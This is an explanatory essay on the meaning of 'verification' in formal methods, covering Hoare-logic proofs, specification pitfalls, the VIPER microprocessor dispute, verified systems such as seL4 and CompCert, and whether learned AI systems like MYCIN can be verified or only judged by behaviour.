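# What "verification" means in formal methods, and whether it can cover machine-learned behaviour

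## What formal methods mean by verification, and how validation differs

Formal methods are a branch of computer science and engineering in which people describe systems mathematically and prove things about the descriptions. Verifying a system means proving that a mathematical model of it satisfies a mathematical statement of what it should do. Chip designers do this routinely, and *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use formal methods.

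Other engineers use the word more loosely, and in many industrial standards a review or a batch of passed tests also counts as verification. The two usages coexist without much trouble for ordinary software, but the difference causes problems for systems that learn from data, such as image classifiers and chatbots. People judge those systems mainly by how they behave, and it is often unclear what a proof about one would establish.

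### The verification question

As Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, set the problem out, a verifier takes three inputs.

- The system model, S, is the mathematical description that the proof is about. It might be the text of a program, together with exact rules for what each instruction does, or a circuit written in a hardware description language. It is distinct from the physical machine that eventually runs.
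- The environment model, E, is the set of stated assumptions about inputs and surroundings: which values can arrive, and what other programs, devices or people might do.
- The formal specification, φ, is a statement of required behaviour in a language with exact syntax and meaning. A specification supplies the criterion for correctness and malfunction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* puts it, and without one the question of whether a device works has no answer.

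The verification question is then whether S, running in E, satisfies φ. Logicians write this as E, S ⊨ φ, where ⊨ means "satisfies". The answer is yes or no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks φ. Some tools support a yes with a proof that a second program can check.

According to Seshia and colleagues, the environment model E usually allows more behaviour than can really occur. For example, a model of a lift's passengers might let them press any buttons in any order at any speed, even faster than a finger could move. A proof that holds for this larger set of behaviours also holds for the real ones within it, but a counterexample may describe something that never happens.

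A proof covers every case that the model allows, whereas a test covers only one. A routine that divides one 32-bit whole number by another has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 18 quintillion, and testing them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. A proof can cover them all at once because it treats the inputs as symbols and uses only what E guarantees about them. The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* traces the remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs" to Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of the field, who made it at a NATO conference in 1969. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception for small finite sets of inputs, where checking a function on every possible input proves it correct. This is a proof by cases, though it is rarely practical.

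Seshia and colleagues broaden "formal verification" to include simulations used to search for violations of a formal specification. Such a simulation can show that a system violates its specification, but it can't show that the system satisfies it unless it covers every case. Non-exhaustive simulation is therefore not verification in the narrow sense.

### A worked example: division by repeated subtraction

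The standard notation for proofs about programs comes from Tony Hoare, a computer scientist then at Queen's University Belfast. Hoare built on work by Robert Floyd, and Pichon-Pharabod (2020), in *Hoare Logic and Model Checking*, mentions a little-known forerunner by Alan Turing from 1949. The example that Hoare worked through in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) is a program that divides x by y, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r. It subtracts y over and over and counts the subtractions:

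```
r := x;
q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;
    q := q + 1
```

The sign := means "becomes". Given 17 and 5, r goes through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q goes through 0, 1, 2 and 3. The program then stops because 5 ≤ 2 is false, giving the answer 3 remainder 2.

A Hoare triple, in its modern form, is written {P} C {Q}. It means that if condition P holds when program C starts, and C finishes, then condition Q holds at the end. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. For division the triple is

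{x ≥ 0 and y > 0} C {x = r + y × q and 0 ≤ r < y}

In the verification question, S is the program together with the rules of the small language it is written in, E guarantees the precondition, and φ is the postcondition.

The loop makes the proof difficult because it might run any number of times. The proof therefore uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop begins and that every pass through the loop preserves. The run above suggests one, since r + 5 × q equals 17 at every stage: 17 + 0, 12 + 5, 7 + 10 and 2 + 15. The invariant is x = r + y × q, together with r ≥ 0. The proof has three steps.

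1. The two opening assignments establish the invariant. Once r is x and q is 0, the equation reads x = x + y × 0, which is true. The remainder is not negative, because the precondition guarantees x ≥ 0.
2. Each pass preserves the invariant. Hoare's rule for assignment works backwards: for a condition to hold after v := e, the same condition with e written in place of v must hold before. For x = r + y × q to hold after q := q + 1, the equation x = r + y × (q + 1) must hold just before. For that to hold after r := r − y, the equation x = (r − y) + y × (q + 1) must hold before that. Multiply out, and −y cancels +y. What remains is x = r + y × q, the invariant as it stood when the pass began. The remainder stays non-negative too, since the body of the loop runs only when y ≤ r.
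3. The loop ends only when y ≤ r is false, so at the end r < y. Add the invariant, and the result is the postcondition.

The argument holds for every pair of numbers that meets the precondition, including pairs no one will ever type in, because it doesn't depend on the values 17 and 5.

The proof so far shows only partial correctness, meaning that if the program finishes, its answer is right. Hoare left termination out and used the precondition "true", which allows y to be 0. When y is 0, each pass subtracts nothing and the loop runs forever. The triple is still true, because it concerns only runs that finish. Gordon (2016), in *Background reading on Hoare Logic*, proves termination using a variant, a quantity that shrinks on every pass and never drops below zero while the loop is running. Here r is a variant if y > 0. Without that assumption, one of the conditions the proof needs is false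 at y = 0, as Gordon points out. Partial correctness and termination together are called total correctness.

Software now does most of this bookkeeping. In *Euclidean division*, Filliâtre writes the example for a verifier called Why3. The human supplies the program, the two conditions, the invariant and the variant. A verifier like this reduces them to logical and arithmetical statements and passes these to automatic provers. It generally does not find the invariant itself, and Pichon-Pharabod calls finding invariants the core difficulty of the method.

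### Proving the wrong thing

Suppose someone forgot to include r < y in the postcondition and required only x = r + y × q. The two assignments r := x and q := 0 would then meet the specification without the loop, and Gordon derives exactly this triple on the way to the full proof. But the assignments are useless as a division program. They return quotient 0 and remainder x whatever the divisor, so 17 divided by 5 comes out as 0 remainder 17. A verifier would still correctly report that the program meets its specification.

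Pichon-Pharabod gives an example of a subtler mistake, in a specification for a program that should put the larger of x and y into z. The postcondition requires z to equal y if x ≤ y, and to equal x if y ≤ x. A program that sets all three variables to zero satisfies it, because the postcondition refers to the values of x and y at the end of the run and the specification allows the program to change them.

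The full division postcondition has the same hole. Consider a program that sets x to 0, y to 1, q to 0 and r to 0. At the end x = r + y × q holds, since 0 = 0 + 1 × 0, and so does 0 ≤ r < y. The triple is true, and the program has divided nothing. The repair is to give the starting values names that the program cannot touch, say a and b:

{x = a and y = b and a ≥ 0 and b > 0} C {a = b × q + r and 0 ≤ r < b}

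The genuine division program passes, because it never assigns to x or y, and the fake one fails. For whole numbers, exactly one quotient and one remainder fit this postcondition, so any program that meets it and finishes has divided correctly. Few specifications pin down the correct result so completely. Even this one took two corrections to write, although division has had a settled mathematical definition since antiquity.

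### Soundness and completeness

A verifier can also go wrong through its own rules of reasoning. It is sound if everything it declares proved is true of the model, but soundness is easy to lose. Many people expect assignment to follow a rule that is in fact unsound, under which a condition that holds before x := e also holds afterwards with e in place of x. Pichon-Pharabod applies this rule to x := 1, starting from x = 0, and derives the postcondition 1 = 0, from which any other postcondition follows. Gordon presents two natural-looking but unsound rules for counting loops before reaching a third with enough restrictions. To guard against such errors, logicians define precisely what each instruction does and then prove, rule by rule, that every triple the rules can yield is true under that definition.

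Conversely, a verifier is complete if it can prove every specification that is true of the model. Hoare logic is not complete, and Pichon-Pharabod explains why with the instruction "skip", which does nothing. The triple {true} skip {P} holds exactly when P is true for all values of the variables. Since P could be any statement of arithmetic, a complete logic of programs would contain a complete proof system for arithmetic, which Kurt Gödel showed cannot exist. For a simple language like the one above, Hoare logic fails to prove a true triple only when the proof needs a true statement of arithmetic that the system cannot prove. Logicians call this property relative completeness.

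There is also no algorithm that can decide whether an arbitrary triple holds. The triple {true} C {false} holds exactly when C never finishes, because "false" can't be true at the end of a run. An algorithm that could decide all triples could therefore decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. This is the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can solve.

Both limits apply to programs in general. For a system with finitely many states, a verifier can in principle be sound and complete because it can examine every state, although there may be too many to examine in practice. A verifier may also run out of time or stop without an answer. Unsoundness is a much more serious defect than incompleteness, because an unsound verifier can approve a system that fails, while an incomplete one only wastes effort on correct systems.

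### From human need to running machine

A sound proof relates one piece of mathematics to another, so it doesn't by itself show that a physical machine works as people want. In *Verification and validation*, Wupper, Meijer and colleagues draw a square with four corners: the properties that people want in physical reality, the specification, the "blueprint" (the system model) and the "artefact" (the running machine). The four sides of the square are the links between them.

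| Link | Question | How people answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Human need and specification | Does φ state the right properties? | Judgement, discussion with users, prototypes |
| Specification and system model | Does S, in E, satisfy φ? | Proof |
| System model and running machine | Does the machine behave as S describes, in surroundings that fit E? | Inspection, testing, controlled manufacture |
| Running machine and human need | Does the machine do the job? | Trials and experience in use |

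A proof shows only that the system model satisfies the specification. The division programs all satisfy theirs, but they are useless because the specification doesn't capture what was needed.

A proof can be valid for a mathematical model but misleading about the machine that runs the program. In mathematics, x + 1 is always greater than x, but many computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of digits, and on some of them the largest number plus one is zero. A proof that relies on x + 1 > x is misleading about those machines. To avoid this problem, Hoare based the division proof on nine laws of arithmetic that hold for non-negative numbers under three treatments of overflow. Real programming languages also depart from the model in other ways. Gordon cites work by G. Ligler showing that the simple assignment rule failed in six ways for Algol 60, a widely studied language of the time.

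One remedy is to prove that the compiler, which translates source text into machine instructions, is also correct, and then to do the same for the circuit design. Confidence in the results is then, in Hoare's words, "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". This narrows the gap between the proof and the machine but doesn't close it, because the circuit design is still a description of a physical object. Computer scientists and philosophers have long disputed how much a proof shows about the object itself.

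The usual way to distinguish verification from validation is with two questions from the software engineer Barry Boehm. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* dates them to 1984 and words them as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. Verification in this sense means checking whether the product complies with its specification. Proof can help with this, but the definition doesn't require any particular method. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, describes verification as a mostly manual comparison of each level of description with the level above it, and validation as running the finished code.

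Validation belongs where a project has to meet human needs. Pezze and Young apply it to the overall specification, which validators compare with what people want, and to the final code. Wupper and colleagues define validation more broadly as any comparison between a formula and physical reality, so it also covers the link between model and machine. The difference is one of terminology, since under either definition the evidence for that link comes from observation.

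The activities also help each other. When an attempted proof fails at y = 0, the author learns that the precondition should have excluded that case, and so learns about the specification as well as the program. Pichon-Pharabod warns students that verified designs may still not work, and recommends using the heavier techniques alongside testing, never in place of it.

### Systems that learn

Training on data determines most of a learned system's behaviour, whereas a person wrote each rule in the division program. The most common kind of learned system today is the neural network, a long series of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions whose results depend on numbers called weights. Networks range in size from thousands of weights to billions. Developers choose the network's structure and a measure of error, and an optimisation procedure then sets the weights by adjusting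 them in small steps to reduce the error on a set of examples. Once training stops, the network is as exact a mathematical object as the division program and can serve as the system model S, but there is no document specifying what each part of it should do. Wing likens a deep network to a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely to write.

This affects verification in two places, one of which is the specification, φ. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for the component of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. Its developers train it on thousands of labelled pictures because they have no definition of a human being in terms of pixels.

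The other is the proof itself. The division proof succeeded because somebody understood why the program works and wrote the reason down as an invariant. Wupper and colleagues observe that in orderly development the information needed for a proof comes along with the design, so designers do well to develop the two together. Training produces weights but none of this information. The problem is older than neural networks. Rushby quotes the software engineer David Parnas on the AI programs of the 1980s, whose builders added a rule each time they met a case that the old rules did not handle. Parnas wrote that the resulting behaviour was usually "poorly understood and hard to predict".

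For a learned model, Wing proposes replacing E, the environment model, with D, the data, which includes data the model has not yet been given. In the division example, "every case" clearly meant all whole numbers x ≥ 0 and y > 0. A network that reads road signs has to work on the images it would receive on the road, not on every possible image, and someone must define those images mathematically before a proof can cover them.

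In machine learning, a "validation set" is data that developers keep out of training and use to compare versions of a model, choose settings or decide when to stop training. The term misleads people who come from software engineering. A high score on the validation set is evidence that the model will do well on further examples drawn in the same way, but it does not prove that the model meets a specification. Developers also cannot use the score to find out whether the labels were the wrong thing to predict, because the validation examples carry the same kind of labels as the training data.

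## The case for keeping the word narrow

On the strict view, reserving the word "verified" for proofs is useful in practice, though it can look pedantic because a good score on held-out data is also a reason to trust a system. People who hear that the division program is verified know what to expect from inputs that no one has tried. They also know to check first that y is never zero and that the machine's arithmetic obeys Hoare's laws. If they hear only that the program gave right answers on a million pairs, they have to guess about the rest.

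With many physical products, it is easy to guess how they will behave in untested conditions. Paulson, in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), points out that an experienced driver can try a car for a short while and predict how it will handle a steep hill or a dirt road. Software is harder to predict from a trial, and Paulson compares it to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew under it.

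Proofs can also form a chain from a program through its compiler to the circuit design, but a test result in the middle of the chain leaves the untested cases open. Computational Logic, a verification company in Texas, built such a chain on a processor called the FM8502. Two of its researchers, Brock and Hunt (1991), write in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* that the processor's complete specification made possible a verified assembler and a verified compiler. If "verified" could also mean "tested and found good", anyone building on a verified component would have to ask which was meant.

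The strict position is respectable only if its defenders admit what a proof leaves out. Critics spelled out much of this between 1979 and 1989, although some of them wanted to show that program verification was hopeless.

### Proofs that nobody reads

People who verified programs hoped to give software the certainty of mathematics. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, replied that mathematicians don't get their certainty from formal deduction. A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people restate it, generalise it and use it. Confidence grows as the theorem survives this scrutiny. The same process exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. A program verification, by contrast, consists of pages of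 shallow steps that no one would read willingly, so it never goes through this social process and people can only take it on faith.

In *Knowing Machines*, a book of essays on the sociology of technology, MacKenzie collects some of the reactions. One critic objected that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that a general election cannot settle the matter. Dijkstra called the paper a "political pamphlet from the middle ages", but conceded that long formal proofs are unconvincing. He defended short, elegant proofs that a human can follow.

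John McCarthy, one of the founders of both AI and program verification, gave a different answer in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989). He wrote that people in the field had expected from the beginning that the proofs would be too long and dull to check by hand, and had meant computers to do it. Trust then rests on the checker, which is worth scrutinising closely because it is a single program that many people use. This deals well with the complaint about length, but people must still read the theorem itself, meaning the specification, the environment model and the rules of the programming language. No checker can tell whether these are the right ones, so something like the social process that De Millo and colleagues describe does seem necessary for this part.

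Their other objections don't depend on the comparison with mathematics.

- People's requirements for a program start out informal, so somebody has to take an informal step to reach anything formal.
- A proof that a program matches its specification is worth most if people wrote the two independently. In practice they repair each by looking at the other.
- Real specifications are long and peculiar. The payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates.
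- Programs keep changing, and a proof about one version may not carry over to a version that differs by a single line.

De Millo and colleagues also worried about how people act once they trust the stamp "VERIFIED". The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for handling run-time errors, reasoning that these "should not occur in verified programs". A designer who removes safeguards because of a proof makes any remaining failure worse.

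The paper's predictions have held up badly. It argued that verifying any system large and flexible enough for real-world work was basically impossible, but people have since verified an operating-system kernel and most of a C compiler. Its warning about the "verified" stamp has held up much better. The AI researchers Derek Partridge and Yorick Wilks, who wanted to judge intelligent programs by other means, also cited the paper.

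### Two models and the world

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who met to assess the threat discounted the report, partly because the system was new and partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

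In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, Smith (1985) saw no reason to believe that a proof of correctness would have prevented the false alarm. The designers had not thought of the moon, so they would probably have left it out of a formal specification too.

Smith argues more generally that designers always work from a simplified model of the world. The designers of some traffic lights, for example, modelled vehicles as things that contain a lot of metal, so the lights miss bicycles. Similarly, the moon was missing from E, the description of the environment in the verification question. Designers write both the program and the specification in terms of such a model, so a proof can show only that the two descriptions agree. Smith says that there is no theory of how the model relates to the world.

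Designers cannot fix this simply by taking more care, either. Smith imagines a contract that requires a refrigerator to stay between 3 and 6 degrees inside. One customer puts a running toaster in it and complains that the refrigerator is too warm. Another runs it upside down. The contract would have to describe proper use as well as the appliance. People manage with incomplete contracts only because they share common sense.

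Smith concluded that computer scientists should replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", and that program verification "should definitely not be called verification". This is stricter than the narrow definition, under which a proof relates a system model to a specification. Defenders of that definition can therefore accept Smith's analysis and still use the word "verification". Smith worried that people outside the field would take "proved correct" to mean that the system will do what they want.

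Much testing has the same gap. A simulated attack tests a warning system against the designers' model of an attack, so it would not have revealed the problem with the moon either. According to Smith, only use in the real surroundings tests whether the model fits the world, and no one wants to run that test on a system meant to fight a nuclear war. Proposals to prove AI systems safe against a mathematical model of their surroundings have the same problem.

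McCarthy used terms from the philosophy of language to separate the two questions. An illocutionary specification concerns the program's own inputs and outputs. For a program that controls landings at an airport, it might require that the program clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. A perlocutionary specification concerns the effect, such as aircraft landing safely. Proving that a program meets the first kind requires only its text and the rules of its language. Proving that it meets the second also requires a theory of how the sensors, radios and pilots behave. For Thule, an illocutionary specification might be "raise the alarm when the radar returns match this pattern", and a perlocutionary one "raise the alarm only if missiles are coming".

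### Programs as physical causes

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that the whole idea rests on an ambiguity. An algorithm is a logical structure that people can prove things about, while a program is a "causal model" of that structure. The program makes a physical machine behave in a certain way, and knowledge of physical causes is always uncertain. He concluded that verification as a "completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance" was "not even a theoretical possibility".

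Fetzer's premise holds for specifications worth having, because these rule something out, and no deduction guarantees, for example, that a chip won't overheat. Taken literally, the premise has trivial counterexamples. If a specification allows any behaviour, we can deduce that every machine satisfies it without looking at the machine.

Fetzer's claim that there is no mathematical proof about a physical machine drew many angry letters to the journal. The dispute was over how much follows from that claim. A year later, the logician Jon Barwise reviewed the quarrel for mathematicians. His *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* treats program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, all of which proves things about a model and then relies on the model's fit with the world. Barwise called confusing the model with the world the Fallacy of Identification, and found some verifiers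 guilty of it. But the fit is better for computers than for most things, because people built them and understand them fairly well. On this view, Fetzer was right that there is no mathematical proof about a physical machine, but wrong to conclude that verification has little value.

Paulson similarly replies that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification can replace testing entirely. McCarthy came close to claiming this when he described the goal of the field as eliminating the testing of programs on individual cases. But he also listed five ways a verified program might still go wrong, including a manual that describes the machine incorrectly and an error in the verifier.

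A misquotation made the verifiers sound more reckless than they were. To illustrate their ambitions, Barwise quoted Hoare's famous 1969 claim that people can find out all the properties of a program from its text by deduction alone. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in to point out that Barwise had dropped a phrase, since Hoare had been speaking of the consequences of running the program "in any given environment". Barwise admitted the slip but replied that the phrase is ambiguous too, since "environment" can mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Even so, the full sentence makes it explicit that Hoare's claim assumes a given environment.

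Barwise thought that Fetzer had missed a harder problem. A full proof that a computer system is correct would need a reliable model of its users and surroundings as well as of the machine. That means modelling what users believe, what they want and how accurately they can handle a mouse. Barwise wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is easy by comparison.

### The VIPER microprocessor

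These arguments became partly commercial with VIPER, a microprocessor the British Ministry of Defence developed in the 1980s for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. MacKenzie gives the fullest history. The technical reports of the time match it on the main points and add details that make the claim of proof look weaker.

John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed the chip at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a ministry laboratory at Malvern. They kept it simple enough to reason about, and made it stop on any error, such as an arithmetic overflow. They described it at four levels.

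- Level A, the top-level specification, lays down how each instruction changes the registers and memory that a programmer can see.
- Level B, the major-state machine, describes the stages of carrying out an instruction.
- Level C, the block model, describes the main components and how they connect.
- Level D describes the logic gates, in enough detail to control the equipment that makes the chip.

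A proof that level D implements level A would have been verification in the narrow sense. The team planned to build this proof from three links: A to B, B to C and C to D.

Cullyer proved the link from A to B by hand in three weeks. RSRE then paid for a mechanical check at the University of Cambridge, where Avra Cohn repeated the proof with HOL, a program that makes every logical step explicit. That took six months and more than a million steps. MacKenzie describes the work as automating Cullyer's outline. Brock and Hunt add that Cohn's work invalidated the hand proof, because she found that level B was wrong. In one place, level B checked for illegal instructions by looking at the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. The mistake did not reach the chips, since level B existed only to help with the proof. The episode is still awkward for De Millo and colleagues, because the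 mechanical proof exposed an error that the hand proof had missed.

No one went on to prove the link from B to C. Cohn tried instead to prove the link from A to C directly and got through more than 7 million steps. The attempt stopped in 1988, partly because finishing it would have taken much more work and been of little research interest, and partly because HOL lacked a theory of operations on bit strings. The one complete machine-checked proof therefore had no part in the final argument for the chip.

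The team checked the link from C to D with a method it called "intelligent exhaustion". A simulator ran the block model and the gate-level design side by side and compared their outputs. To save time, the engineers marked some inputs as unknown. If one input of an AND gate is low, for example, the output is low whatever the other input is, so a single run covers both possibilities. The method is a proof by cases if the test patterns cover every case, but RSRE never proved that its 6,000 or so patterns did. The number of patterns for an adder's carry output roughly doubles with each extra bit, which made it impractical to check the 32-bit arithmetic unit as a whole this way. The engineers checked it in 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the complete unit. They had also written level C in two languages, with no proof that the two versions agreed.

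Even a complete chain would have proved less than a buyer might think. Level A left out several safety features, including the one that stops the chip when the memory fails to respond. It also defined addition as an operation on strings of bits and did not connect this with the addition of signed numbers, so a programmer could not have used it to prove that a program adds two such numbers correctly.

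The sellers were less careful. In its main paper on the chip, RSRE said its team had used formal methods "to prove that gate-level realizations conform to this top-level specification", although MacKenzie notes that the same paper made clear that part of the proof was unfinished. In 1988 Charter Technologies, a small English firm, took a licence to sell VIPER software and tools. Marketing literature from that year advertised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification, and the technical press reported that mathematicians' methods had shown the design to be free of faults.

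Cohn (1988) reported on the unfinished proof in *Correctness properties of the Viper block model*, and included a section on the limits of the word "verification" that warned against using it carelessly. Part of the objection was that the proof was incomplete. The rest would have applied even to a complete proof, because a formal specification may not capture what the designers intended and a gate-level description is not a chip. Cohn thought the language of proof could give people a false sense of security, and that the results could be "catastrophic" if they took the claims to mean that design failure was impossible.

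NASA meanwhile commissioned Brock and Hunt to review the evidence. They interviewed the designers in 1989 and accepted only Cohn's A-to-B proof as formal. Their employer was something of a rival, since it was developing its own verified processor, but Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of their draft. Kershaw, who led the project, wrote a foreword to the published report. In it, he expressed confidence in the design based on informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips. He also conceded, alluding to Fetzer, that strictly speaking no one can claim a proof of any physical device.

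In July 1990 the trade paper *Computer Weekly* reported that Teknis, an Australian firm using VIPER to control railway crossings, was threatening legal action for misrepresentation. Windley (1990) circulated the article to HOL users in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. In the article, Charter claims that no one showed it Cohn's 1988 report until mid-1989, and the ministry calls the dispute "a matter of interpretation of the words used".

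Charter sued the ministry in the High Court in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested this, but Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no judge had to rule on what counts as a mathematical proof.

Martyn Thomas, the head of a British software company, defended the claim after the lawsuit ended. He argued that if only fully formal deductions count as proofs, most of mathematics is unproven, and that the informal standard mathematicians accept should satisfy engineers. This is a fair point about the word "proof", but it does little to support the claim about VIPER. An informal proof still has to cover every case, and the team had no argument that its test patterns did. In April 1991 the ministry issued a standard for safety-critical software in which it distinguished "Formal Proof" from "Rigorous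 Argument" and said the second was no substitute for the first.

No one had found a fault in the design of the VIPER chips. MacKenzie says that the design had received unprecedented scrutiny, and "partly proved and intensively simulated" would have been a true and rather impressive description. The sellers chose a stronger word, so customers could not tell which parts of the design the proof covered. This is the loss that the strict position predicts.

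### Where the bugs are in verified systems

Verification has since reached much larger systems, so there is now some evidence about what the narrow kind delivers. One of the best-known examples is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the central program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, a colleague who knows the project, what people still test in it. Klein listed five things:

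- code inside the kernel that the proof takes on trust
- versions of the kernel, set up for other uses, that the proof does not cover
- whether the functions that the kernel offers to other programs are the ones people intended
- speed and other properties to do with time
- how the kernel works together with other software

The list closely matches what the proof leaves out. The specification omits timing, the other software belongs to the environment, and what people intended is a question for validation. Nobody has to retest at random, because the theorem shows where the untested risks are.

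CompCert, a C compiler, can be compared with unverified compilers. Its developers proved that the central stages of translation preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, wrote a tool that generates random C programs, ran them through several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert at first, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others, but CompCert's wrong translations came from parts that the proof did not cover. After its developers fixed these errors, about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no further wrong translations. This result comes only from testing, but it differs strikingly from the results for the other compilers, whose optimising stages had many such errors.

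*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs found through code review and testing in three research systems. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None of the 16 was in the communication protocols themselves, where bugs are common in unverified systems.

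A user whose server has crashed may not care which side of the boundary the bug was on, so the study is good evidence for Cohn's warning as well as for the value of proof. It also suggests that testers of a verified system should focus on the points where the proof makes an assumption about something outside it. They can do this only if the people who announce the proof also publish its assumptions.

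A narrow definition of "verification" excludes most useful programs. De Millo and colleagues gave the example of SYNCHEM, a program for synthesising organic chemicals. If it synthesises a chemical, it works, and they could not see how to turn that standard into something to verify. They wanted programmers to aim for reliability instead, as bridge builders do. Smith observed that people usually accept a program because it has worked well for some time where they use it, and that a proof is at best extra insurance. A defender of the narrow definition can agree with both and call SYNCHEM reliable or well tested, but would object to calling it verified because that invites people to rely on it in cases no one has covered.

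## The case for judging intelligent systems by their behaviour

People judge one another much as De Millo and colleagues judged SYNCHEM, by how well they do the job. A hospital appoints a doctor based on training, experience and the opinion of colleagues, without requiring a specification of how the doctor should behave. If a program gives equally good advice, it seems odd to reject it for lacking a specification.

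### SPIV, SAT and RUDE

In 1986, Partridge and Wilks turned this attitude into a theory in *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?*, which compared three methods of making software.

- SPIV stands for Specify-Prove-Implement-Verify. Programmers first write a complete specification, and trust in the program rests on a formal proof of correctness. Partridge and Wilks took this to be the ideal of Dijkstra and Hoare.
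- SAT stands for complete Specification And Testability. It drops the proof but keeps the complete specification, and every run of the program must give a result that is decidably right or wrong. They thought most practical software engineers worked this way and regretted the missing proof.
- RUDE stands for Run-Understand-Debug-Edit. Programmers run the program, work out why it behaved as it did, change it and run it again. This was the traditional method of AI, and they wanted to turn it from "hacking" into a discipline.

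Partridge and Wilks's main argument, which is about language, is that SPIV and SAT can work only if the behaviour to be modelled forms a decidable set, meaning that some algorithm can tell whether any candidate belongs to it. But however someone describes the meaningful sentences of English, other people can produce one that the description excludes, and they do so in everyday conversation. For example, a rule that only animals drink would exclude "my car drinks petrol", which any driver understands.

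They concluded that correctness is the wrong standard for such a program, and wrote that the "criteria of intelligence are adequacy and flexibility". A sentence in its context has several more or less adequate readings, so insisting on a yes or no for each is a mistake. They proposed validating adequacy instead, which they loosely described as a lack of major failures in performance.

This left the strict engineers with two options. They could say that nobody should attempt problems without a formal boundary, which would rule out much of AI. Or they could say that the boundary exists but researchers haven't found it yet, which Partridge and Wilks thought was plainly false for language. Although they favoured RUDE, they expected SPIV to give better programs where it applies, and they admitted that a version of RUDE that reliably yields robust, maintainable software was "not close at hand".

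The argument from decidability is weaker than it seems, because an undecidable set can have an exact definition. No algorithm can identify all the programs that eventually stop, but the definition of stopping is exact, and the variant in the division example proves that one particular program stops. Language lacks an exact definition that people accept. The petrol example is good evidence that any proposed definition will fail in some cases, and so that nobody will write a complete specification of understanding English.

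SPIV and SAT, as Partridge and Wilks define them, both require a complete specification, so their argument does not apply to partial ones. A partial specification can require that a program never prescribe a drug listed among the patient's allergies without defining good medical treatment. Much conventional verification is also partial. The specification of seL4, for instance, omits timing, but the proof is still useful.

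### The blind trial of MYCIN

The best-known attempt to judge an AI program by its behaviour concerned MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s. It advised doctors on drugs for serious infections, using rules based on specialists' experience. Doctors often have to start treatment before a laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN had to work from incomplete evidence.

The developers' first two studies had disappointing results. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project, reports that specialists approved about 75% of the program's advice both times, although the developers had improved the rules considerably in between. The specialists knew they were judging a computer, and some seemed to hold that against it. One commented that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". The developers also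 did not know what score a human specialist would have got.

The third study dealt with both problems. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes how a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case. They put these in a standard format and a random order and sent them to eight outside specialists, who did not know that one prescriber was a program. Each specialist first wrote down their own recommendation, then rated all ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable.

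| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable, out of 80 | Cases approved by a majority, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
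| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. The resident fell below all but one of them and the student came last, which suggests that the ratings tracked skill. This is good evidence that MYCIN could prescribe for meningitis about as well as Stanford's specialists, but its lead over the best of them was two ratings out of 80, which is too small to show that it was better.

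Yu and colleagues also wrote that the data "demonstrate the program's reliability". That is a strong conclusion to draw from ten patients, although they mention further tests on several hundred cases. Rushby remarks that small trials like this show that a system can work well, but not how often it works badly.

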